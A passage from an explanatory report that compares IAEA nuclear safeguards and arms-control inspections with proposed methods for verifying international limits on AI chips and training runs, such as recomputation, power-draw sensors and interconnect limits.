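Current evidence suggests that reaching even the pessimistic end of the range would take much better tracking than exists today. Koopmanschap and Barten's million unaccounted chips are about 5 per cent of their total, and smugglers moved about 3 per cent of the world's capacity into China over a few years. The scenario's inspectors would have company records that outside researchers lack, so a lower figure is possible if enforcement is competent. Members of the group disagreed about this part of the analysis and say they are still very uncertain.

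A small percentage can also be a large number of chips. The scenario projects about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch, the secret project has 500,000, about as many as OpenAI had at the start of 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, the loosest of the proposed treaty limits, in about two months.

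The AI Futures Project nevertheless expects such a project to advance slowly, because the monitored companies would have about 200 times as much compute for research. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that the hidden compute would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The group also thinks, with less confidence, that a project of this size would very likely be discovered before then.

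Critics doubt that a shortage of chips would hold the secret project back for so long. The project could take new methods from the monitored companies, whose research the plan would make public, and pursue research that the agreement bans. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, after five years 500,000 H100-equivalents could do what takes about 120 million today. One critic points out that some estimates put the human brain at about 10^15 operations per second, roughly as many as a single H100, so nobody can be sure that a dangerous system needs more chips than a secret project would have. In response, the group would let monitored companies grow by adding chips but restrict the search for better algorithms, since a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a chip.

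Whether the hidden share is tolerable therefore depends on the agreement's aim. If the aim is to stop either country from gaining a decisive lead, 500,000 hidden chips against 200 million may not be a serious threat. If the aim is to stop anyone from building a certain kind of system, the hidden chips are a threat if 500,000 are enough to build it, however large the monitored programmes are. An agreement that dismantled most of the world's AI chips would make cheating more rewarding, because the same hidden cluster would be a much larger share of what was left.

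## Inspecting nuclear material and facilities

Nuclear inspectors have had a right to enter facilities and check nuclear material since the 1970s, whereas nobody outside an AI company has a general right to enter its data centres and count its chips. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Much like in a financial audit, the government keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check the accounts against the material itself.

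### The accounts

The government gives the agency an inventory of its nuclear material, then reports any changes. According to the IAEA glossary, the full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel, not from the time it is mined.

The government also supplies design information for each facility, such as its layout and the points where the operator measures material. Inspectors check that the building matches the design, since an extra pipe or an unmarked room could be used to remove material. Under the original rule, a government could wait to supply this information until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The modified rule requires the first information as soon as the government decides to build, according to a 2026 IAEA report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*.

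The operator takes stock periodically, usually once a year, and draws up a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 350 kg and has 447 kg at the end, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Even when nobody has diverted any material, the difference is rarely exactly zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks in pipes or goes out with the waste.

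A dishonest operator could remove 5 kg and write down false weights so that the books still balanced. Inspectors therefore measure some of the same items themselves. If the operator has hidden a theft this way, his figures will tend to be higher than theirs. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty* (2016), a paper by the agency's analysts, describes how the agency combines these paired measurements with the plant's figure for unaccounted material.

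### How much material, and how soon

Safeguards agreements promise "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of declared material to weapons or unknown purposes. The model agreement defined neither phrase. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of technical experts worked for several years to quantify both phrases, the risk of detection, and the chance of a false alarm.

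The table gives the agency's standard values. Highly enriched uranium means uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to turn it into bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | As for the metal | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
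| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Both sets of numbers are open to criticism. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so 8 kg allows for some losses in manufacture, but the American government has since said that 4 kg can be enough. For metal, the detection goal is also longer than the conversion time, so the agency could meet its goal and still discover a theft only after the thief had finished the bomb parts. The country plans described earlier can adjust how often inspectors visit but not how fast metal can be machined.

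### How many items to measure

Suppose a store holds 1,000 sealed cans, each with 0.8 kg of plutonium according to the operator. Someone who wants 8 kg could empty ten of them and fill them with something else. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the IAEA sets its sample by the chance of finding at least one such item when enough are false to yield a significant quantity. The agency uses an approximate formula:

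n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items, d the number of false ones, and b the accepted chance of missing them all. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, b is 0.1:

n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.794) ≈ 206

The exact calculation gives 205 cans. Inspectors who accept a 50 per cent chance of detection need to measure only 67. If a single can held a significant quantity, d would be 1 and they would have to measure 900 of the 1,000 cans for a 90 per cent chance, so a store with a few large items needs a nearly complete check.

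The thief might instead take a tenth of the plutonium from 100 cans. By the same formula, inspectors would need to measure only about 23 cans, but with an instrument that can distinguish 0.72 kg from 0.80 kg. If he took 1 per cent from every can, a handful of very accurate laboratory measurements would be enough. Because inspectors don't know which strategy he has chosen, they combine many quick checks with fewer careful ones. The formula assumes that they choose cans at random and that measuring a can with missing plutonium always reveals the loss. If the operator can guess which cans they will choose, the chance of detection could be far lower than the formula gives.

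### Why large plants are harder

A can either contains its plutonium or it doesn't. In a reprocessing plant, the dissolved fuel moves through tanks and pipes and the operator has to estimate how much plutonium is there. Take a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, with a measurement error of 1 per cent:

1% × 8,000 kg = 80 kg = 10 × 8 kg

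The error alone is as large as ten significant quantities.

The 80 kg can be treated as one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely random errors spread. Inspectors who accept a 5 per cent chance of accusing an honest plant should then raise an alarm only when more than about 132 kg is unaccounted for. A theft of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing has been stolen. Inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of noticing a theft only if it reached about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities.

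More frequent balances improve detection up to a point. The plant would handle 667 kg in one month, so a 1 per cent error would be 6.7 kg, and the chance of noticing 8 kg stolen within the month rises to about a third. But twelve such tests a year would carry a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing were missing, and a thief could take less each time over a longer period. A full stocktake also normally means stopping the plant.

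Japan's older plant at Tokai shows how large the gaps can become. In 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that, over about 25 years, the plant's records had come up short by 206 kg of plutonium, roughly 3 per cent of the total and more than 25 significant quantities. They later attributed most of the shortfall to waste and decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Nobody produced evidence of theft, but the accounts could not have ruled it out. Inspectors at large plants therefore have to monitor the process as well as check the material balance.

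### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Once inspectors have measured the material in a container, they can seal it to avoid measuring it again. The seal shows whether someone has opened the container, but doesn't prevent them from doing so. Simpler seals have unique markings that inspectors can compare with their records, while electronic seals monitor a loop of fibre-optic cable and log each time the loop is opened. Inspectors must also examine the container and how the seal is attached, because a thief could cut through the back of the container without touching the seal.

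Cameras and other instruments monitor facilities between inspectors' visits. At a research reactor, for example, sensors can record the temperature and flow of the cooling water. The agency uses these readings to calculate how much power the reactor has produced, and from that whether the operator could have used the reactor to make undeclared plutonium. These devices maintain continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements.

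When a seal is broken or a stretch of video is blank, the IAEA measures the material again, because neither anomaly proves theft. Where remeasuring would be difficult, as with spent fuel in a heavy storage cask, it normally uses two forms of surveillance in case one fails. These checks depend on continued access. If inspectors cannot return to replace a camera or check a seal, the old measurement shows only what was there on the day they made it.

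### What a clean conclusion covers

Each year the IAEA publishes conclusions about the countries it inspects, and conclusions with similar wording can rest on very different amounts of checking. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, at the end of 2020 the agency had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 72 countries, and that declared nuclear material did in another 103.

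The conclusions are narrower still for countries outside these agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items. The agency found that those items remained in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. All three are generally thought to have nuclear weapons, which they built with other material, so the finding was correct but did not cover their weapons programmes.

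### Looking for what nobody declared

After the discovery of Iraq's secret plants, the IAEA worked to check that countries' declarations were complete. This work led its board to approve the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, a supplementary agreement that each country can choose whether to sign. Countries that sign must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can also visit more places, generally with a day's notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site.

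Inspectors can also take environmental samples. They first swipe their own hands and clothes, in case they have carried in particles from another plant. One inspector then wipes a surface with clean cotton while a colleague handles everything else, to avoid contaminating the sample. The laboratory can analyse the whole swipe or single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Analysing single particles can reveal a mixture that the average conceals. One particle of 90 per cent enriched uranium among 999 natural ones of the same size would raise the average enrichment only from 0.71 to 0.80 per cent, but an analyst who examined that particle would recognise it at once.

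Samples can also show when plutonium was separated. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion in 1990. Plutonium contains an isotope that slowly decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since indicates when the plutonium was separated. The agency's samples pointed to several separations over about three years. The declaration was therefore wrong, though the samples could not show how much plutonium it left out. Inspectors asked to visit two suspected waste sites in 1993, and North Korea refused.

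Even a clear result can have an innocent cause. In 2003, swipe samples from Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared making. The particles showed that such uranium had touched the equipment, but not that Iran had made it. Iran said they had come from second-hand centrifuge parts, and tests of similar parts from Pakistan later largely supported this.

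Sampling also requires inspectors to be at or near the right building. The protocol allows for sampling over a wide area, but the IAEA cannot seek access for this until its board has approved the method and the arrangements. The agency still relies mainly on path analysis and tips, both described earlier, to find the building.

### Reconstructing South Africa's production

South Africa signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement in September 1991 and declared a stock of highly enriched uranium. The uranium came from a pilot plant at Valindaba that operated from the 1970s until 1990. Inspectors could weigh the stock, but they also had to judge whether it was all the country had ever made.

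They worked backwards from the plant's operating records, using the uranium-235 balance given earlier. If the plant had produced more than South Africa declared, some uranium-235 would be missing from the total.

The first results showed apparent discrepancies, which is not surprising for a method so sensitive to measurement error. In the textbook example, making one significant quantity of 90 per cent uranium leaves about 6 tonnes of tails. If inspectors overestimated the uranium-235 in those tails by 0.05 percentage points, the balance would be wrong by about 3 kg. For a programme that made eight significant quantities, the error would be 24 kg, nearly enough for another bomb. After more work on the records and the tails, the agency concluded in 1992 that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration, within the normal uncertainties.

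The uranium turned out to have come from the six bombs that South Africa disclosed in March 1993. The agency then added weapons specialists to its team, examined the dismantling records, and watched the country's two nuclear test shafts being made unusable. It found no sign that South Africa had kept back any material.

The South African case is encouraging because inspectors had found the declared amount of nuclear material credible before they knew what it had been for. It also shows a limit of material accounting, which had not revealed the bombs. However, South Africa wanted the inspectors to succeed. It opened its sites and provided years of operating records, which a government with something to hide might falsify or destroy.

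### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the current test of how useful an audit remains when inspectors cannot return. On 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. It had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the rest, largely from the plants' past operation. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. In line with this figure, Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said the stock was enough for as many as ten bombs.

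Before the strikes, the agency knew the weight of Iran's declared uranium to within a few kilograms. But Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and had since kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops, so even then the agency could not say how many centrifuges Iran owned or rule out secret sites.

Inspectors left Iran in June 2025. They visited some undamaged facilities that autumn under an agreement reached in Cairo, but Iran ended the agreement in November, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. Since then they have seen only the Bushehr power station. On 13 November 2026 Grossi reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. He added, in passages quoted by The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), that the agency could not rule out diversion.

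The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was particularly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has ever entered. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due the next day, when the bombing started. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

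Grossi did not report that any uranium had been diverted. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, has stressed this, telling its board in September that it had never reported the diversion of "one gram" (Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). But the agency has not found that the uranium is still in place either. The figure of 440.9 kg is now a historical measurement. Uranium-235 decays far too slowly to have shrunk the stock, but the bombing may have buried or scattered some of it, and Iran could have made more if it had working centrifuges.

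Outside evidence adds little. In early 2026 the agency's analysts saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the material. In March Grossi said he believed a significant amount was still there. Neither the images nor his statement establishes what the vehicles carried.

The length of the gap matters more, because the agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month and by mid-November had been unable to check for 17 months. By the estimates given earlier, one group of 175 advanced centrifuges would take 25 to 50 days to turn 60 per cent uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. In theory, one hidden group in working order could have processed the whole stock in those 17 months. There is no public evidence that Iran has done this, but inspectors can no longer rule it out from the safeguards record.

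If inspectors returned and found a tenth less uranium than in June 2025, the missing 44 kg would contain about one significant quantity. They would still have to work out whether it was under rubble or in another building, and the seals and cameras that might have helped them have long since stopped being useful.

### Iran's reasons for refusing access

Najafi argues that the attacks have made inspection impossible. He cites two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which he reads as letting a country suspend an obligation that unforeseen events have made impossible or fundamentally changed. He also points out that the agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons.

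A second reason is that inspection data could help the United States and Israel choose targets. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* (2026), from the Iranian outlet ABNA24, says that Tehran believes the United States has access to what inspectors learn. An American offer of $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work has increased this suspicion. The Business Times reports that Grossi wrote to Iran promising to try to protect confidential information.

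The argument that inspection is impossible is more plausible for the bombed sites than for the others. In June 2026 the IAEA listed 13 declared facilities that the strikes of June 2025 had not affected. Three were units at Bushehr, and the agency had no access to the other ten that spring. Iran also owes the agency a written report on its nuclear material, which it could send without letting inspectors in. Iran might withhold the report for fear of giving away targets, since it would have to disclose where the uranium is. But a government that had diverted the uranium would also withhold the report, so the refusal does little to show which explanation is right.

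The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board in November that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning. In September, the board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Some Iranian politicians want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a step Grossi called unwise, according to Perfil's *Rafael Grossi advirtió que el OIEA lleva más de un año sin* (2026). Withdrawal would remove the treaty basis for inspections.

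After Grossi proposed a gradual return, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand access to the attacked sites until it condemned the strikes. In Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026), he also denies concealment and says that Iran built underground to protect its facilities from attack. That is plausible after two bombing campaigns, so a tunnel is poor evidence of its owner's intentions.

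### Counting weapons and watching a factory gate

The United States and Russia have verified limits on their own forces more simply, by checking finished weapons. New START, in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and bombers twice a year, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened it with the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

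New START inspections also relied on sampling, but with a much smaller sample. If one missile in 20 carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would catch at least one about 40 per cent of the time. That detection rate was tolerable because a few extra warheads would not have changed the balance between the United States and Russia, which each had more than a thousand. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

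The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, so even one would have been a violation. A factory at Votkinsk in Russia made compliance hard to verify. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much the same from outside. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors lived beside the plant and monitored its gate around the clock. They could measure any vehicle large enough to carry the banned missile, and they used an X-ray machine to check inside the long canisters. Soviet and later Russian inspectors similarly monitored a plant in Utah.

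Monitoring a factory's gate is cheap and keeps most of the work inside confidential, but it can detect a banned product only if the product has to pass through that gate. The United States later accused Russia of building a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. That missile was made by a different company, at a different site from the monitored factory.

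Both treaties could largely leave out the stages before the finished missile because each side already had a large arsenal and wanted to limit its size or composition. When a country has no bomb, inspectors are trying to stop it from finishing its first one, so they have to start with the uranium.

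## Checking what declared AI chips are used for

After counting the chips in a declared data centre, inspectors still have to find out whether the chips are training a large model, serving customers or running experiments. They cannot tell this from the chips themselves, so they need other evidence that the owner's account of the work is true and complete.

### Recomputing a sample of the work

Much of the later research builds on a scheme that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed for rules on large training runs. It has three parts:

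1. Firmware, the basic software built into each chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for inspectors to retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
3. Governments monitor the supply of chips so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock.

The proof depends on recomputation. Training is a long chain of small updates, and developers save the weights at intervals along the way. A verifier can start from one saved point, rerun the next stretch with the declared code and data, and see whether the result matches the next saved point. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how a verifier would do this for randomly chosen segments. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them:

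chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of a run's segments are false, checking 230 at random gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. As with the sealed cans of plutonium, a small random sample can cover a large stock. If a run of 10^26 FLOP has 100,000 segments, 230 of them contain 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could recompute in about a week at 40 per cent utilisation. If only 0.1 per cent of the segments are false, the verifier needs about 2,300 checks for the same chance. Even 1 per cent of this run is 10^24 FLOP, the size of run that the strictest treaty proposal would ban.

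The formula assumes that a false segment always fails the check. In practice, the same AI calculation can give slightly different results each time, so the verifier has to accept an approximate match. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fabricate a record that passes, and they list testing for such forgeries as an unsolved research problem.

Recomputation also checks only recorded work. If a developer trains a second model and leaves it out of the record, recomputing samples from the record will not reveal it. Shavit's snapshots could, because they would contain weights that match no declared run, but only if the developer cannot tamper with the firmware.

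### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues ask three questions about a known data centre: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it obeyed the rules, and whether the chips did anything else. A cheat will target whichever check is easiest to defeat, so a strong check on one question cannot make up for a weak check on another.

They propose six largely independent layers of verification. The table summarises their assessment, with readiness updated from research published in 2026.

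| Layer | What it measures | What the verifier must trust | Readiness | What defeats confidence in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The code and data the chip runs | The chip's designer, maker and firmware | Commercial versions exist, but a state could probably break them | Design flaws that only new chips can fix |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, servers or racks | The tap and the computers that analyse its records | Designs | Encrypted traffic and links the tap cannot reach |
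| Analog sensors | Power, heat or electromagnetic signals | The sensor, and separate computers for rerunning work | Prototypes on single chips | Different work can draw the same power |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | That someone who knows will speak | Ready | A small, loyal group |
| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | That liars will contradict themselves | Ready | Well-prepared liars |
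| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked systems | The agency that reports the findings | In use | Counter-intelligence; other countries cannot check the evidence |

Security features in the chip offer the most detailed evidence. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software. With confidential computing, a program that both sides have approved can process encrypted data and sign the result. Together, these features could produce certificates that record which code and data were used to build a model.

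The verifier has to trust a chip that the other side operates and may have designed. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

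Assessments of confidential computing from 2026 differ mainly depending on the opponent considered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the technology needs more research before governments can rely on it to certify AI work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers it good enough to start with for commercial models. He cites a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected shared code, then ran it on private data from several organisations. But he would not count on the technology to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

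For that case, Harack suggests that chips produce cryptographic commitments, which are short data fingerprints that the developer cannot later match to different data. The verifier would then check the original data in a neutral data centre guarded by both sides. Harack expects a fuller system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

Network taps copy a random sample of the traffic inside a data centre. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, so the traffic can show which chips are working together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture this traffic for later checking, but the device exists only as a schematic design so far. The fastest links are often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip, so tapping them would require manufacturers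 to redesign the hardware. A tap further from the chips captures less of the traffic, and encrypted traffic is of little use unless the developer shares the key.

A more ambitious device, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. The device's enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Research funding has been modest compared with the cost of the chips. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for these devices in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of hardware mechanisms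 in 2025.

The three layers that depend on people need little new technology. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a violation on that scale would have many potential witnesses. Employees can expose a false declaration only if they know what their employer declared, so Baker and colleagues suggest showing them parts of the declaration in confidence and giving them regular meetings with the verifier. People can also protect the technical layers, because tampering with the chips requires people who could report it. This evidence would be weaker if AI did so much of the work that few people were needed.

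### What a power cable reveals

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a power sensor around the cables supplying a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of other activity. Their software sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before.

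The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in the chip's power draw when the software updated the weights, a step that doesn't occur when serving a model. Power drops because the chip spends much of this step waiting for memory.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training in four ways, such as slowing it down or mixing it with serving. They tested a detector on each disguise after it had learned from the others, and it caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The hardest to catch combined serving with a method that trains only a small set of added weights. The detector caught this one 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the power dip raised that to at least 98 per cent. On average, the disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so even one that escaped detection would make a secret run much slower.

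Their detector needed examples of training, but Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built one from recordings of permitted work alone on an H200, and it flagged anything that looked different. In one day's recordings, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes each, among declared serving. The detector caught every burst, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but one every 8.8 hours on each of 100,000 chips would give inspectors about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

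The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with 340 five-second samples. When he added 18 samples of training to them, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms to reveal the fault. It still recognised ordinary training, so it would have passed a simple test. The verifier therefore has to supervise the original recording and test the detector with disguised as well as ordinary training.

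Both experiments were far smaller in scale than a frontier data centre. Each used one chip, and Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, while the largest in Gargiulo and Kulp's study had 21 billion. Neither experiment included an opponent who could keep adjusting a disguise until the detector failed.

A sensor on one chip also cannot distinguish an experiment from a small part of a large run, since both are training. The verifier would need to combine the sensor's readings with network evidence showing how many chips are training the same model.

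### How much work a power meter can miss

A meter might also show whether a data centre did more computing than it declared, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much extra work a dishonest operator could hide. The answer is the smaller of two limits, both expressed as a share of the machine's capacity:

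energy limit = h × (e_high − e_low) ÷ e_hidden + b

time limit = (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. Each declared operation uses between e_low and e_high of energy, depending on the numbers being processed and where they are stored, and each hidden operation uses e_hidden. The term b allows for uncertainty about the machine's idle power, and g is how much faster the hidden work runs than the declared work.

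On Nvidia A100 chips, declared 16-bit operations cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Hidden 8-bit operations cost as little as 0.51 and run twice as fast. The idle allowance comes to about 0.26. The operator can hide most by declaring 42 per cent of capacity:

energy limit = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

time limit = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

The operator could therefore hide slightly more work than the machine could do at full speed in the declared format, while its power use still appeared consistent with its declared work. This is a cautious upper bound, because the operator may not be able to meet every favourable condition at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent of capacity.

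The bound falls sharply, to 5.9 per cent, if the verifier can rerun the declared work under known conditions and impose further restrictions. If the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, up to 4.6 × 10^25 operations could still go unnoticed in 90 days, nearly half of California's threshold. The calculation assumes that the declared work took place, which the verifier cannot confirm with a power meter.

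### Using inspectors in place of new technology

Scher and Thiergart accept that most of the technical methods need years of research, but argue that physical access can often take their place. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. They could start almost immediately if governments let them in.

Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips to prevent a large training run without reading anyone's code. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it but a very slow link to the outside. If the group writes 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second at four bytes each, it needs to send only 0.4 megabytes a second. Training a model with 100 billion weights across many such groups by the standard method would require exchanging about 200 gigabytes at every step. Each exchange would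 take nearly six days over a link of that speed, and a full run has many thousands of steps.

Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the model, and Scher and Thiergart think the limit would require only minor changes to existing equipment. The limit would become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. It also suits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where much of the computing is generating text, as in serving customers.

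Chips that could run trained models but not train new ones would make the check simpler. The market for chips specialised in running models has grown since 2024, but *Summary*, from MIRI, the research institute where Scher and Thiergart did their study, warns that a determined government might still find a way to train models on them.

Access is itself hard to obtain. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses and looked for an AI equivalent of each. Three of them illustrate the range:

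| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | News, company announcements, research papers and leaks about AI models and chips | High; researchers can build it without permission |
| Voluntary reporting | Summaries of compute use, safety tests and outside audits | Medium; companies already publish some of this |
| Inventory of nuclear material | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low; no authority can demand it |

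A hardware list is technically one of the simplest things to ask for, so its low rating reflects the lack of a body with the power to require it. Scher and Thiergart's substitution therefore replaces a technical obstacle with a political one, and they acknowledge that it would take "substantial political will".

An inspectorate would also need staff. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, compare salaries of $80,000 to $130,000 for international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI. They also find, from data on 33 arms control treaties, that international inspectorates have used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom governments send to each other's sites. They propose relying mainly on continuous monitoring of AI computing and sending inspectors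 when the monitoring shows something unusual.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip count soon goes out of date if the owner can move chips between visits. One remedy is to have each chip answer signals from servers at known locations. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since the network may be busy. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

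In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require checks on the location of exported AI chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the final bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

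*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the act that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can show whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The department could choose location signals, or it could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site instead. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that nothing in the wording requires these audits to be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

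The industry's public and private positions seem to differ. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

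Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip is used for, because a chip that stays in its approved data centre can still train any model its owner chooses.

### Thousands of small experiments

Most of these methods are designed to find or rule out a large training run, but most of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 went on other work, including experiments. An experiment of 10^22 FLOP occupies 100 H100s for about three days at 40 per cent utilisation. Ten thousand such experiments add up to 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold, but each one is far below it. Of the treaty proposals compared earlier, only the strictest would monitor experiments of this size.

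Limits on the links between chips would not stop these experiments either, because a group of 128 H100s with no outside connection could complete 40 of them in 90 days. Baker and colleagues confine their six layers to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so that verification doesn't intrude on smaller projects. This limit is sensible if the rule concerns large models, but an observer who wants to know how far a programme has got, or who has to enforce a ban on research into better training methods, would miss most of the relevant work.

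The alternative is to account for all the compute. Scher and Thiergart describe a register in which a data centre records what its chips have done. The verifier confirms as many entries as possible, then works out whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

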